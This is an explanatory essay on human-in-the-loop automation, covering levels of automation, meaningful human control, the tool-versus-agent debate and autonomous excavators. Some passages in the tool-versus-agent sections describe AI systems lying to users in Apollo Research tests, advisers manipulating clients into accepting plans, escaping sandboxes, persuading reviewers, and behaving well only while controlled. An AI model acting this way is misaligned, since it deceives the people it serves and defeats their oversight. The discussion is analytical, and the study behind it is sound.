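# Human-in-the-loop automation: machines that act only under human direction, and the limits of that design

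## What it means for a machine to act under human direction

In human-in-the-loop automation, a machine does part of a task by itself but cannot take certain actions until a person orders or approves them. The phrase began in engineering. Lawmakers, soldiers and software companies have since applied it to systems ranging from weapons to chatbots, and its meaning has become vaguer. The supervisor is the person who sets the machine's task, watches it, approves its actions or takes over from it. Most disputes about such machines concern how much of the job the supervisor still controls.

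An operator digging a drainage trench forty metres long and a metre deep can control the excavator in several ways. She can sit in the cab and work the levers. She can work the same levers from an office across town, watching through cameras on the machine, which is called remote control or teleoperation. She can use a more automated excavator that computes each pass of the bucket, draws it on her screen and stays still until she presses a button. Or she can load the surveyor's plan, press start and watch the machine dig the whole trench, keeping her hand on a stop switch.

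The operator is *in the loop* when she uses the cab controls, the remote levers or the approval button, because the bucket cannot move until she orders or approves the movement. She is *on the loop* when the machine digs to its plan by itself while she watches and can stop it. If she goes home and the machine keeps digging, with nobody able to intervene in time, people are *out of the loop*.

An operator is on the loop for an action only if they can intervene in time. If a gas pipe shows up on the camera when the excavator's bucket is half a second away, the operator can't react soon enough, so they are out of the loop for that stroke while still on the loop for the trench as a whole. Because the terms describe a person's place with respect to one action, all three can apply to the same excavator on the same morning. The operator approves the start (in the loop), watches the digging (on the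 loop), and has no part in the automatic corrections that keep the bucket level (out of the loop).

People use "in the loop" and "on the loop" inconsistently. Wilson, Swana and colleagues write in *Humanwashing* (2026) that "on the loop" usually signals that a person could intervene but need not. In the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen recall that engineers originally spoke of a person "in the loop" who could halt the system, and they accuse policymakers of adopting "on the loop" to move people further away from it. So two companies can both promise a human in the loop when one means that a person approves every action and the other means that a person can stop the machine.

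Wilson and colleagues would rather stop talking about a loop altogether. A robot has a real loop, in which information flows in from sensors and instructions flow back to motors. A program that sorts loan applications has no such return path, and they argue that talk of a loop there mostly serves to make the program look safe. They call this "humanwashing", after greenwashing. The complaint seems fair for software of that kind, but we can still ask whether a loan decision waits for a person, whether or not we describe the process as a loop.

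### Supervisory control

A machine that digs to a plan while someone watches is under *supervisory control*, in which a person sets goals and limits and a computer runs the machine between instructions. Much of the early thinking about supervisory control came from undersea work. In the 1970s divers were reaching depths where work was very dangerous, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do one-off seabed jobs on its own. A compromise was to give a remotely operated arm a modest computer and leave the planning and judgement to a person at the surface. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers might share control of undersea vehicles, their arms and their sensors.

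In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan describe SUPERMAN, an experimental system in which the operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine performed the well-defined subtasks, such as taking a nut off a bolt. The operator moved the arm to the nut and recorded the position, then set the grip and a half-turn. After each half-turn, the arm pulled gently. If the force on it exceeded a set value, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm went back, let go, gripped again and turned again. Otherwise, the nut was free and the program ended.

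While the program ran, the operator could press a stop button or take hold of the control arm and steer by hand. Unlike stopping, taking over required an extra step. The operator's control arm and the robot's arm were usually in different positions at that moment, and they had to be aligned, by hand or automatically, before manual work could go on.

In *Automation*, Sheridan later listed six jobs for a supervisor: planning the operation, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing faults, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. A supervisor exercises much of their control over an unscrewing arm or a trenching machine before it moves, by choosing positions, forces and limits.

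Writers on artificial intelligence make a related distinction between tools and agents. *Tool AI* answers questions or does a set task on request and leaves decisions to its user. An *agent* chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without approval for each step. A program that reads a site survey and suggests a route for the drain is a tool. An agent told to get the drain installed might choose the route, order the pipe and dispatch the excavator. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether developers should build tools or agents, though a product can combine the two, such as an agent that needs its user's approval for payments but for nothing else.

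### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank also proposed a scale, which has outlasted the undersea work. It defined levels between no automation and full automation, at a time when people tended to talk as if a system either was automated or was not. The wording in general use is close to that in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table paraphrases it and adds the trench as an illustration.

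| Level | What the computer does | In the trench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and does everything | The operator digs by eye |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen shows every possible next pass |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three passes |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows one pass, which she may dig or ignore |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The machine digs the pass once she presses a button |
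| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The machine counts down ten seconds, then digs |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The machine digs and reports each pass |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The machine keeps a log that she can open |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | The software filters what reaches her screen |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The machine digs without her |

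Even an ordinary excavator doesn't quite fit level 1, because hydraulics, not the operator's arms, move the earth. The wording in PetroWiki, an online reference for petroleum engineers, fits better: the person does the whole task except for the machine's actual operation.

The sharpest break comes between levels 5 and 6. Wilson and colleagues ask designers whether the machine acts unless someone halts it, or only when told to. If the operator has dozed off, the bucket stays where it is at level 5, but at level 6 it goes into the ground after ten seconds. A small change to the software reverses the effect of her silence and moves her from in the loop to on the loop.

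Above that point, the scale mostly describes what the person finds out. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in who or what determines whether she hears about an action that has already happened. A prompt report might let her prevent the next pass, but not the one reported. The scale also has no clear place for a supervisor who watches continuously and can interrupt a movement halfway, which is how many people picture supervision.

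In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan mentions critics who complained that the levels gave no guidance for designing a system, and replies that the levels were never meant for that in the original paper. His reply seems right. A higher number is neither better nor worse, and the scale doesn't measure how well the machine does its work.

### Four functions

A single number for a machine's level of automation also doesn't show which parts of the task are automated. For example, two excavators could both be advertised as semi-automatic. One might measure its position by satellite, compare the bucket with the surveyor's drawing and display how many centimetres remain to be dug, while the operator moves every lever herself. The other might repeat a stored digging stroke whenever the operator presses a button, but have no data on where the drawing puts the trench.

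Parasuraman and colleagues deal with this by splitting the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The excavator with the display is highly automated in gathering and analysing information but hardly at all in deciding and acting. The one with the stored stroke is highly automated only in acting. They also fail differently. A faulty sensor on the first misleads the operator, who could still notice something odd about the soil, whereas the second will push its bucket through whatever is in front of it.

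The split also applies to software that controls no physical equipment. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) discusses several decision-support systems, including COMPAS, which American courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The software does the analysis and the judge makes the decision. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) insist on similar boundaries for AI agents between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. They argue that limiting the data an agent may read does not limit what it may do with its tools, so its actions need separate controls.

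It is less certain how well the four functions describe real operators. In a reply to the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of this kind may not capture how operators of complex systems behave, and that their predictions can fail to match observations. The functions are still useful for identifying which part of a job a machine has taken over, but they are much less useful for predicting what the person will do with the rest.

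### Three senses of "under human direction"

A promise that a machine will act under human direction can mean that a person chooses its goal, approves each of its actions, or can stop it. These forms of control often occur together, as they do for an operator in a machine's cab, so it is easy to overlook that one can be present without the others.

A person can choose a machine's goal without being present while it acts. An engineer can program an undersea vehicle with a route, release it and lose contact until it surfaces. The engineer directed the dive in the sense of deciding its purpose, but no one is in the loop while it lasts. A person can also approve a machine's actions without choosing its goal. A night-shift worker who confirms every pass of an excavator may have had no say in where the trench goes, or whether there should be one. A passer-by who hits the emergency stop halts the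 machine without having chosen its goal or approved its actions.

Each kind of direction also requires something different from the person. Choosing a goal takes foresight, because the plan has to cover what the machine may meet. A machine digging from a drawing that omits a gas pipe can hit the pipe. Approving actions takes repeated attention at the machine's pace. Supervising with the power to stop the machine usually takes less effort, but the person has to notice trouble early enough, and Leins and Kaspersen at the Carnegie Council point out that many automated systems act in milliseconds.

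The difference between approving an action and setting a goal shrinks as the action gets larger. Approving a single pass of an excavator's bucket is close control, but approving the whole trench with one click is hardly different from choosing a goal and leaving. A rule that a person approves every action therefore means little unless it specifies what counts as one action.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, distinguish the power to define an AI system's goals from final authority over crucial choices, and want people to hold both. Under their scheme, a system may handle low-risk routine work by itself and propose decisions under human supervision when the risk is moderate, but may only support a human decision-maker when the risk is high, as with a surgical robot. This is a sensible way to ration human attention, provided that the people who sort tasks by risk do so correctly.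 Their sorting is also a form of direction, and it happens before any approvals.

### Meaningful human control

A person can formally hold all of these powers and still control very little. The campaign group Article 36 therefore introduced the phrase *meaningful human control* in a 2013 report on British weapons, and its use has since spread well beyond weapons. It means that the person has the information, time and authority to change what the machine does.

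In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observe that someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but not in control. Someone with real influence over the machine may also lack control if she misjudges what it can do or cannot react properly under the circumstances. They argue that naming a responsible person does not solve this problem, because criminal responsibility normally requires knowledge, intention and opportunity, and blaming a person who lacked them is unfair and hard to defend in court.

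Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a decision-making process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive two necessary conditions from this view.

One condition for meaningful human control is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. An excavator that follows its drawing to the centimetre and cuts a gas pipe has done what its operator instructed, but it hasn't tracked her reasons, which included not hurting anyone, because its behaviour depended only on the drawing. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with classical control theory, which concerns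 the causal link between controller and machine. Tracking concerns whether the machine's behaviour varies with its controller's reasons. A direct physical link between the two doesn't guarantee this, and a machine working far from its controls could in principle achieve it.

The other condition is *tracing*, which requires that the outcome can always be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. In Kozlovski's account, that person must understand what the system can do and appreciate her own moral responsibility for it. His example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Designating the safety driver as the responsible party would not be enough to satisfy tracing. The driver would also need suitable training, the physical and mental capacity for the role, and a car built so that she could act on her responsibility. The framework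 is deliberately open about whether the responsible person must understand the system's inner workings or only its usual behaviour.

Neither condition requires a person in the loop, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly say that designers can combine high autonomy with human control. Nor does having a person in the loop guarantee human control. Suppose the operator chose the trench, approves every pass and has a stop switch, but neither she nor the designers know that the sensors miss plastic pipe. She has every form of direction from the previous list, but nobody in the chain understands the machine well enough to meet the tracing condition.

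The two conditions, tracing and tracking, are influential but not settled. A review of the medical literature, *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, found tracing in 17 of its records and tracking in 12, but no consistent view of which conditions are essential. Liu and Xu also report that "meaningful human control" has no universally accepted definition.

Kozlovski raises a difficulty within tracking itself: reasons do not always single out one best action. The drain, for example, might have two acceptable routes, one that damages the roots of an old tree and another that closes a road for a day. A machine might weigh every relevant reason and still have no ground for preferring either route, so its response to human reasons would not determine which one it digs. A designer could have the machine stop and hand the decision back to a person, but that works only if its software can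 detect that the reasons do not settle the choice.

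## The argument that AI will be built as supervised tools

Many people expect AI systems to stay under human direction because the people who pay for machines want machines that follow instructions. A contractor buys an excavator to dig where the drawing shows, and would send back one that picked its own sites. Laid out in steps, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

- Buyers want specific tasks done.
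- Owners do not want a machine that can overrule them.
- Limited machines are easier to specify and to make safe.
- Owners give a machine more autonomy only as it proves reliable.
- Therefore nobody has a reason to build a machine with open-ended authority, meaning one that chooses its own projects and carries them out whether or not its owner agrees.

Writers have defended different parts of this argument, and they disagree about how closely a person needs to supervise the machine. The argument is a forecast of what people will build, so someone could accept all of it and still worry about how people will use the tools.

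### Tools that only display their answers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for building AI as a tool in 2012. He was criticising the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which studied how to give a very powerful AI safe goals. In the passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he complained that the institute assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an agent. An AGI is a system that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones.

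Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and the driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. He described both tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can write instructions for displaying the answer without writing any for acting on it.

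He thought that nearly all existing software allowed this. IBM's Watson spoke its answers aloud when it played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but it could also just list its top candidates with a score for each. He concluded that people should picture AGI as a tool by default. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, such a tool would be at around levels 2 to 4, where the computer offers options and the person acts.

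Karnofsky allowed for a tool to gain autonomy. If it needed more data, it would first propose a way to collect some, and a person would review the proposal. Once particular steps clearly worked as intended, programmers could remove human review of them, one domain at a time.

### Services, and agents with limits

The engineer Eric Drexler applied similar reasoning to the whole AI industry in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability at once. He expects developers to meet demand with a growing collection of task-focused systems, including systems that develop new systems. He calls this *comprehensive AI services*. In his view, if the collection can do everything a single self-improving AGI agent could, the agent offers "no compelling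 value" and would be harder and riskier to build.

Drexler uses cancer research as one of his test cases. Other writers had worried that a superintelligent agent with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects, because nothing in the goal ruled that out. Drexler replies that biomedical research isn't a single task. Scientists run experiments, funders compare proposals, physicians treat patients and regulators check what the others do. Separate AI systems could help with each job, and the law already requires human oversight of several of those jobs.

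Drexler's scheme readily allows agents as products, such as a self-driving car, which chooses and carries out a long series of actions but has a bounded job. He also does not want a person to approve everything. In research on AI itself, he distinguishes *participation*, in which people act inside the process and may slow it down, from *guidance*, in which they set its objectives, and *monitoring*, in which they watch for danger and can intervene. He thinks people could give up participation to gain speed and keep the other two.

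The journalist Timothy Lee comes to a similar position from using coding agents. In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI, he describes testing Claude Code, a program that writes software by running commands on the user's computer. The program required his permission before doing anything potentially harmful. Lee often didn't understand the proposed actions or the reasons for them, and he got tired of approving commands, so he gave it blanket permission for many common ones.

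Lee therefore relies less on approvals than on limiting what the agent can reach. Claude Code had access only to files in the directory where it was working. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules run each copy of the agent in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to keep it from affecting anything outside. Security engineers call this the *principle of least privilege*. Companies apply it to staff when they issue a key that opens only one office, but staff need wide access because they do many jobs in a week. An agent's owner can instead make a fresh copy for each job, give it only the files that job requires, and delete it afterwards.

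People review the agent's finished work before using it. Software companies already run automatic tests on new code, have an experienced developer read it, release it to perhaps one per cent of users at first, and keep the old version in case they need it. Lee expects important decisions outside software to keep a similar order of proposal, review and execution.

These arrangements give people different roles. A person using Karnofsky's basic tool is in the loop for every action it recommends, while Drexler's monitors are on the loop. Nobody needs to watch the agent inside Lee's sandbox, so people are out of the loop for its individual steps, but a reviewer is in the loop for the decision to use the finished code. If people are bad at approving actions one by one, a design that depends on those approvals has a serious problem, but Lee has already partly conceded this point.

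### What buyers want

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, wrote a long reply to Karnofsky. According to the 2023 forum post *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, he argued, among other points, that tool AI is harder to build than it sounds and is not obviously how developers will build AGI.

Yudkowsky observed that most software acts without first making suggestions to a person. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval. Factory robots move their own arms, although engineers could in principle have built bracelets with blinking lights that told workers how to move theirs. People notice the programs that make suggestions to them, so those programs seem more typical than they are. Designers include human advice when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, which is often not the case.

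This seems to refute Karnofsky's claim about the default form of software. It mostly doesn't affect the premise about buyers, because a fuel controller that acts without human approval still does only one job.

The premise is weaker for buyers who have many jobs to fill. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) note in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that narrow systems often need major changes, or a complete redesign, for each new task. A system that could learn many tasks would save owners that expense. And as narrow machines take over the predictable work, more of the remaining work will require adaptability. Buyers who want specific tasks done can therefore come to want a general machine. Drexler would reply that broad ability doesn't require broad goals, since a translation system could know a great deal about the world and still only translate.

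That reply works as long as the task itself has limits, as digging a trench does. The instruction "Make as much money as you can" is clear but leaves the means almost entirely open, so the premise is a rather poor fit for someone who wants the highest possible return on an investment. Drexler counts machines with that goal among the particularly difficult cases.

### Owners who want to stay in charge

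Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, discussed whether owners would accept a machine that could overrule them. The exchange appeared under an essay on the brain as a learning machine. One commenter divided AI into three kinds. *Passive* systems stop once they have answered a request. *Limited* agents perform specific functions and have overrides that work. *Maximal* agents have a wide range of powers, and any safety features they have may not work.

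The commenter argued that nobody has a motive to build a maximal agent. People who believe in democracy distrust benevolent dictators, and a dictator would not want a superhuman rival. Armies want drones with more autonomy, but no army gains from a weapon that might attack it, so armies will pay for better control alongside autonomy.

The opposing side quoted section 5.1.1 of the survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy. They expect the owner of a question-answering system to be tempted to turn it into an agent, because an agent would pursue the owner's goals far more effectively. Automated trading systems act too fast for anyone to approve each trade, and some missile defence systems give their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala and Yampolskiy generalise from such cases that autonomous systems are likely to dominate any broad domain that combines high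 stakes, adversaries and a need for rapid action. Once one side uses them, its opponents may have little choice but to give their own systems more control too.

The defender of limited agents replied that the survey's examples were themselves limited agents. Automated traders, for example, act without approval but have kill switches and checks for absurd orders. The defender answered the worry about a slippery slope from limited to maximal agents by comparing it to politics, where voters willingly give some power to some politicians but still resist giving all of it to one person.

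The two sides were partly answering different questions. The survey gives good reasons to expect people to move from in the loop to on the loop where speed matters, but much less reason to think that an army or a trading firm would want a machine that could refuse to stop. Owners can still lose control without choosing to. Elsewhere in the survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that as society came to rely on AGIs, they would become increasingly hard to replace, even if they no longer obeyed. For example, an army might keep a stop switch but never dare to use it because doing so would mean losing the war.

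Drexler gives defenders of this argument a better answer than the analogy with politicians. He separates tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile, from strategic ones, where the stakes are higher, there is more time, and people may disagree about what counts as success. Competition will push people to hand tactical decisions to machines. But a system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. People can even decide on a fast response well in advance, as American planners did when they spent decades on a nuclear strategy that allows for an immediate counterstrike. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out.

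The claim that people will keep strategic authority is plausible for big decisions that come up one at a time. It is less reassuring when many small, fast decisions together produce an outcome that nobody chose. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010. No senior trader had to give up strategic authority for that crash to happen.

### Whether limits make a machine safe

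The case for limited machines is partly common sense. The commenter who defended them on LessWrong compared limiting machines to setting speed limits. A country can forbid very fast driving without working out how to make the fastest possible car safe. Similarly, a car needs only a few human values if its job is to go where its passenger says. Drexler adds the engineering argument that developers can test task-focused components separately, reuse the ones that work, and have independent systems check one another's proposals for faults.

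Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but very hard to turn into a program. Karnofsky had sketched a tool in a few lines of code. Yudkowsky found that the sketch relied entirely on four abilities it did not explain: understanding what the user wants, predicting the results of actions, finding a good plan without checking every possible one, and explaining the plan to the user.

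Explaining the system's recommendations is a large problem on its own. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the true answer is a search through billions of possible sequences of moves. If an AI system says that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people can't verify that the protein will fold as predicted. Designers could require plans that people understand, but then they would have to define understanding so that the system couldn't meet the definition in some unwanted way. Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would require much the same specialists as building a safe agent.

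In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong writes that a plan from a very capable system would be a long series of steps, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, rather than a phrase like "cure all diseases". The person choosing among plans sees only the system's summaries of them, so her choice can be no better than the summaries. Armstrong treats the user-friendly summary, which Karnofsky had mentioned almost in passing, as nearly the whole problem.

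People can't reliably get an accurate summary by asking the tool for several and picking the best, because they don't know what the summaries leave out. Designers might instead score a summary by whether people later agree that it was accurate, but then a plan to alter people's minds until they agreed would score very well.

Armstrong also argues that a tool would favour plans that are hard to refuse. An agent could simply begin a plan that requires a long series of murders. People carrying out the same plan for a tool would grow suspicious after the first death or two and stop, so a tool that predicted this failure would rank the plan low. It would give a high rank to plans that people never want to stop, or want to stop only when it is too late. He judges a tool only slightly safer than an agent acting freely.

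Several readers objected that Armstrong had assumed an opaque system. One gave the example of spam filters. Engineers understand how a filter works and what to adjust, even though the individual numbers inside it mean little to a person. Another reader answered that more accurate classifiers are already much harder to read. A more promising objection was that a tool only reports which plans would score highly if somebody followed them, and doesn't try to bring about a high-scoring outcome.

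Drexler develops this last objection into a rule for designers. Suppose a plan has value *V* if the client accepts it and none if she doesn't, and she accepts it with probability *p*. An adviser optimised for results will maximise *p* × *V*, and can do so by raising *p* through flattery or concealment. If the adviser is instead optimised for results *on condition that the client accepts*, it will maximise *V* alone and gain nothing by manipulating her.

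In a hypothetical case, replacing an old drain would save its owner £10,000 and repairing it would save £8,000, but she has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing to replacement and a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to repair. The adviser optimised for results values replacement at £5,000 and repair at £7,200. It will either recommend repair or play down the disruption of replacement until her chance of agreeing to it passes 72 per cent, above which replacement has the higher value. The other adviser ranks replacement first whatever her chance of agreeing, so it gains nothing by hiding the disruption.

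This answers Armstrong's point about seductive plans if training really produces an adviser of the second kind. It does little for the client who cannot understand the plan. Drexler accepts that avoiding harmful plans still depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed. He also expects that developers competing for users will often do better by offering appealing advice than sound advice. How advice can turn into authority depends on the people who receive it.

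Many current products aren't limited machines. In a lecture at Gresham College, Jones (2026) describes large language models as open-ended, with no single ground truth to measure them against. Developers cannot control them by verification alone, so they rely on containment, which means filtering what goes in and out, monitoring behaviour and keeping people involved in decisions. As with Lee's sandboxes, these limits surround the machine and are not part of its design.

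A reader of Lee's article pointed out that a sandbox fails if the system can hack its way out, and human approval fails if the system can persuade people to approve its plans. Lee says near the end that he doesn't really believe in superintelligence. The reader thought Lee should have said so at the start, which seems fair because much of his confidence depends on that view.

### Whether autonomy follows reliability

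The argument assumes that owners will give a machine more autonomy only as it proves itself, which is how a careful engineer would behave. The LessWrong defender of limited agents adds that a record of reliability is a kind of empirical proof of safety. Such records can build up quickly. Drexler notes that a thousand self-driving cars pooling their data gather a given amount of experience in a thousandth of the time one car would need.

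But Lee's own experience with Claude Code fits the premise poorly. He widened the program's permissions because approving its commands was annoying. The directory limit kept the risk down, and he was only one user, but his example shows that a user can give a program more autonomy without any new evidence that it is reliable.

Competition could have the same effect on whole organisations. Lee quotes a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, who warn that companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back on expensive human checks or lose to rivals that do. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern, makes a broader economic case that agents will beat tools.

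Lee replies that banks and hospitals could already work much faster with less review but don't, because a serious mistake would hurt them more than the delay does. If a factory takes a year or more to build, a week spent checking an AI system's blueprint hardly matters. The check may even improve the blueprint, since the chief executive may notice that she forgot to mention something. This argument is persuasive for factories, but less so for work done entirely on a computer, where checking may take up most of the time.

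Even an owner who waits for evidence can misread it. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a later post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes two ways this could happen. The "Lance Armstrong problem", named after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean for years while concealing his doping, is that good behaviour is hard to tell from the appearance of good behaviour. The "King Lear problem", named after Shakespeare's king, who handed his kingdom to daughters who had flattered him, is that an AI system might genuinely behave well while people control it, but differently once it controls them. A longer record of supervised work would not settle the matter, because all the evidence would come from supervised conditions.

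Lee discusses tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which models given conflicting goals by their developer and their user sometimes lied to the user. He takes the result seriously, but observes that organisations have always employed people with hidden motives, and limit the damage by not letting any one of them decide too much. That is a good reason to keep the limits in place, but the King Lear problem begins when the owner removes them because the machine has a good record.

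### Who might build the other kind

Even if all four premises hold for most buyers and owners, some people may still have a reason to build a machine with open-ended authority. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention people close to death or on the losing side of a war, who might release a dangerous system because a small chance of rescue is better than none. They add that some designers might have moral reasons for wanting advanced minds to have more freedom. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* notes that a few people want AGI to be as capable and independent as possible, even if that leads to human extinction, because they regard it as the next step of evolution.

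Many people dream of building AGI, and Drexler thinks somebody is likely to do it unless others actively prevent it. But he claims that by then the rest of the world could have very capable AI services of its own to help with security.

Karnofsky's account of tools makes it harder to defend the claim that nobody will want to build agents. If programmers can easily replace "carry out the action" with "display the action", they can as easily change it back. Karnofsky did consider people who might launch an agent to get ahead in a race for power. He answered that they would be ignoring ordinary caution and would probably ignore any theory of safe goals too, so the remedy was security to stop them. That answer is sensible, but it replaces a prediction about what people want with a policy that somebody has to enforce.

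A separate objection is that a perfectly directed machine will serve a malicious person as well as a kind one. If a terrorist or a would-be dictator sets the goal, better supervision, clearer summaries and a more reliable stop button all make the machine more useful to them. Gwern notes that people can misuse even a safe tool, and Sotala and Yampolskiy note that AGI could give the groups controlling it overwhelming military, economic or political power.

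The defenders mostly accept this objection. The LessWrong commenter held that responsibility for what a tool does ultimately lies with its user. Drexler lists help for bad actors among the risks of AI services and hopes the same services will help detect and stop them. Lee, who takes the threat of engineered viruses seriously, suggests tighter surveillance and regulation of the laboratories that could make them. These answers rely on police, regulators and rival powers, since supervision does not prevent harm that the supervisor intends. The objection therefore doesn't refute the forecast that AI will be built as supervised tools, but it does make the forecast much less reassuring.

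### What the argument predicts

Karnofsky made the boldest prediction, that AI would mostly display answers for people to act on. It has not held up well as a general picture, since Lee already describes autonomous agents doing real work. Drexler and Lee allow for agents and predict that their owners will keep them within limits. Later evidence could support or weaken each premise of this second version.

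| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers want specific tasks done | Agents sell for set jobs, with permissions to match | Buyers pay for agents with broad aims, such as running a business, and few limits on the means |
| Owners do not want a machine that can overrule them | Owners keep stop controls and use them even when stopping is costly | Owners keep stop controls that they can no longer afford to use |
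| Limited machines are easier to specify and make safe | Agents stay within their limits, and reviewers catch the serious faults | Agents get around their limits, or persuade reviewers to pass bad plans |
| Autonomy follows reliability | Permissions widen after good test results and narrow after failures | Permissions widen because approvals are tedious or a rival has moved first |

Both sides expect the number of agents to rise, so a rise would not settle the argument. If a single group deliberately built a machine to act beyond anyone's control, that would disprove the claim that nobody has a reason to build one, but it would not show whether most buyers and owners behave as the premises describe.

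The premise about reliability may be the easiest to check, because companies often leave dated records of when they test their agents and what they permit them to do. If a company lets its agents make payments a week after a competitor does, and runs the safety tests the following month, it did not wait for evidence of reliability, even if the agents pass.

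## Excavators and mining trucks: one person directing several machines

Excavators fit the forecast of supervised tools about as well as any machine does. But an owner can keep a machine strictly to its task and still cut the human attention it gets from a full-time operator to a tenth or a hundredth of one person's day. Mining companies have done this with trucks for years, and construction companies are starting to do it with excavators.

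### An autonomous excavator at work

According to Power Progress' *Gravis Robotics brings Physical AI to construction* (2026), an operator using the Gravis system starts a job by uploading a digital drawing of the site to a tablet. The tablet then shows the planned final shape of the ground, the site's boundaries and any buried utilities. At a trade show in Las Vegas in March 2026, a visitor who volunteered used the tablet to make a 13-ton Hitachi excavator dig a trench by itself.

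A boundary on the drawing can also serve as a *geofence*, a line on a digital map that the software will not let the machine cross. The software checks the excavator's satellite position and the angles of its arm against the line. A geofence doesn't keep people out of the area, and if the map is wrong, the boundary may be wrong too.

*AES* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2020) is one of the fuller public accounts of autonomous digging, though it is now several years old. It describes an autonomous excavator developed at the Chinese technology company Baidu; the team published a journal version in *Science Robotics* in 2021. The machine uses cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to build a three-dimensional picture of the material it has to move. Software marks the rocks, puddles and hard lumps in the picture and locates the waiting truck.

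A planning program then chooses where the bucket should first touch the pile and how far it should drag before lifting. The developers trained this program on human operators' choices. A second program plans a path for the arm that avoids the truck and other obstacles, and a controller moves the joints along it. Each scoop changes the pile's shape, so the machine has to scan the pile again before the next one.

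Soil also resists the bucket with a force that is hard to predict. In 2017, Dominic Jud, Marco Hutter and colleagues at ETH Zurich worked on this problem with a method that, according to Zhao and colleagues, limits the force between the bucket and the ground during a stroke. Hutter later worked on digging free-form trenches with a walking excavator.

In a basic test with uniform soil, Baidu's machine took an average of 25.0 seconds to scoop, swing to the truck, empty the bucket and swing back, while a human operator took 23.6 seconds. The machine was slower because of the swing to the truck, which took it 8.5 seconds against the operator's 6.2. But it filled its bucket to 105 per cent of capacity, against the operator's 86 per cent. At those rates, the machine would move about 15 per cent more soil per hour, although the developers claim only rough equality with an experienced operator.

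The machine handles many interruptions without help. It lifts away a rock that blocks its work and plans its strokes to avoid a puddle. If the bucket hits something it cannot penetrate, the arm stops. If the sensors detect something unexpected in the working area, such as an animal, the software can trigger an emergency stop. A person can also take control in an emergency.

Baidu had not yet allowed for snow or ice, which illustrates a general weakness of stopping rules. A machine can stop and call someone only when its software recognises a problem. If the software misses a problem, someone has to be watching to notice it.

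Zhao and colleagues report that the excavator achieved "24 hours per intervention" in a stress test at a waste-recycling plant. The 6.5-ton machine loaded industrial waste indoors for a whole day without help, at 145 scoops an hour. This is impressive for work that exposes human operators to toxic dust and collapsing piles. But it is weaker evidence of how often the machine needs help on average. Measuring that would take many runs, including some that ended with a person stepping in.

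### Where the supervisor is now

Newer machines are in use outside test sites. Bedrock Robotics (2026), a San Francisco company founded by former engineers from the self-driving car company Waymo, announced in August that excavators with its equipment were working on customers' sites with no operator in the cab. The sites include a water treatment plant in Nevada and two large earthmoving projects, one of them in Texas. Bedrock fits sensors and a computer to a contractor's existing excavator in a day. The excavator then digs according to a plan set by a site manager.

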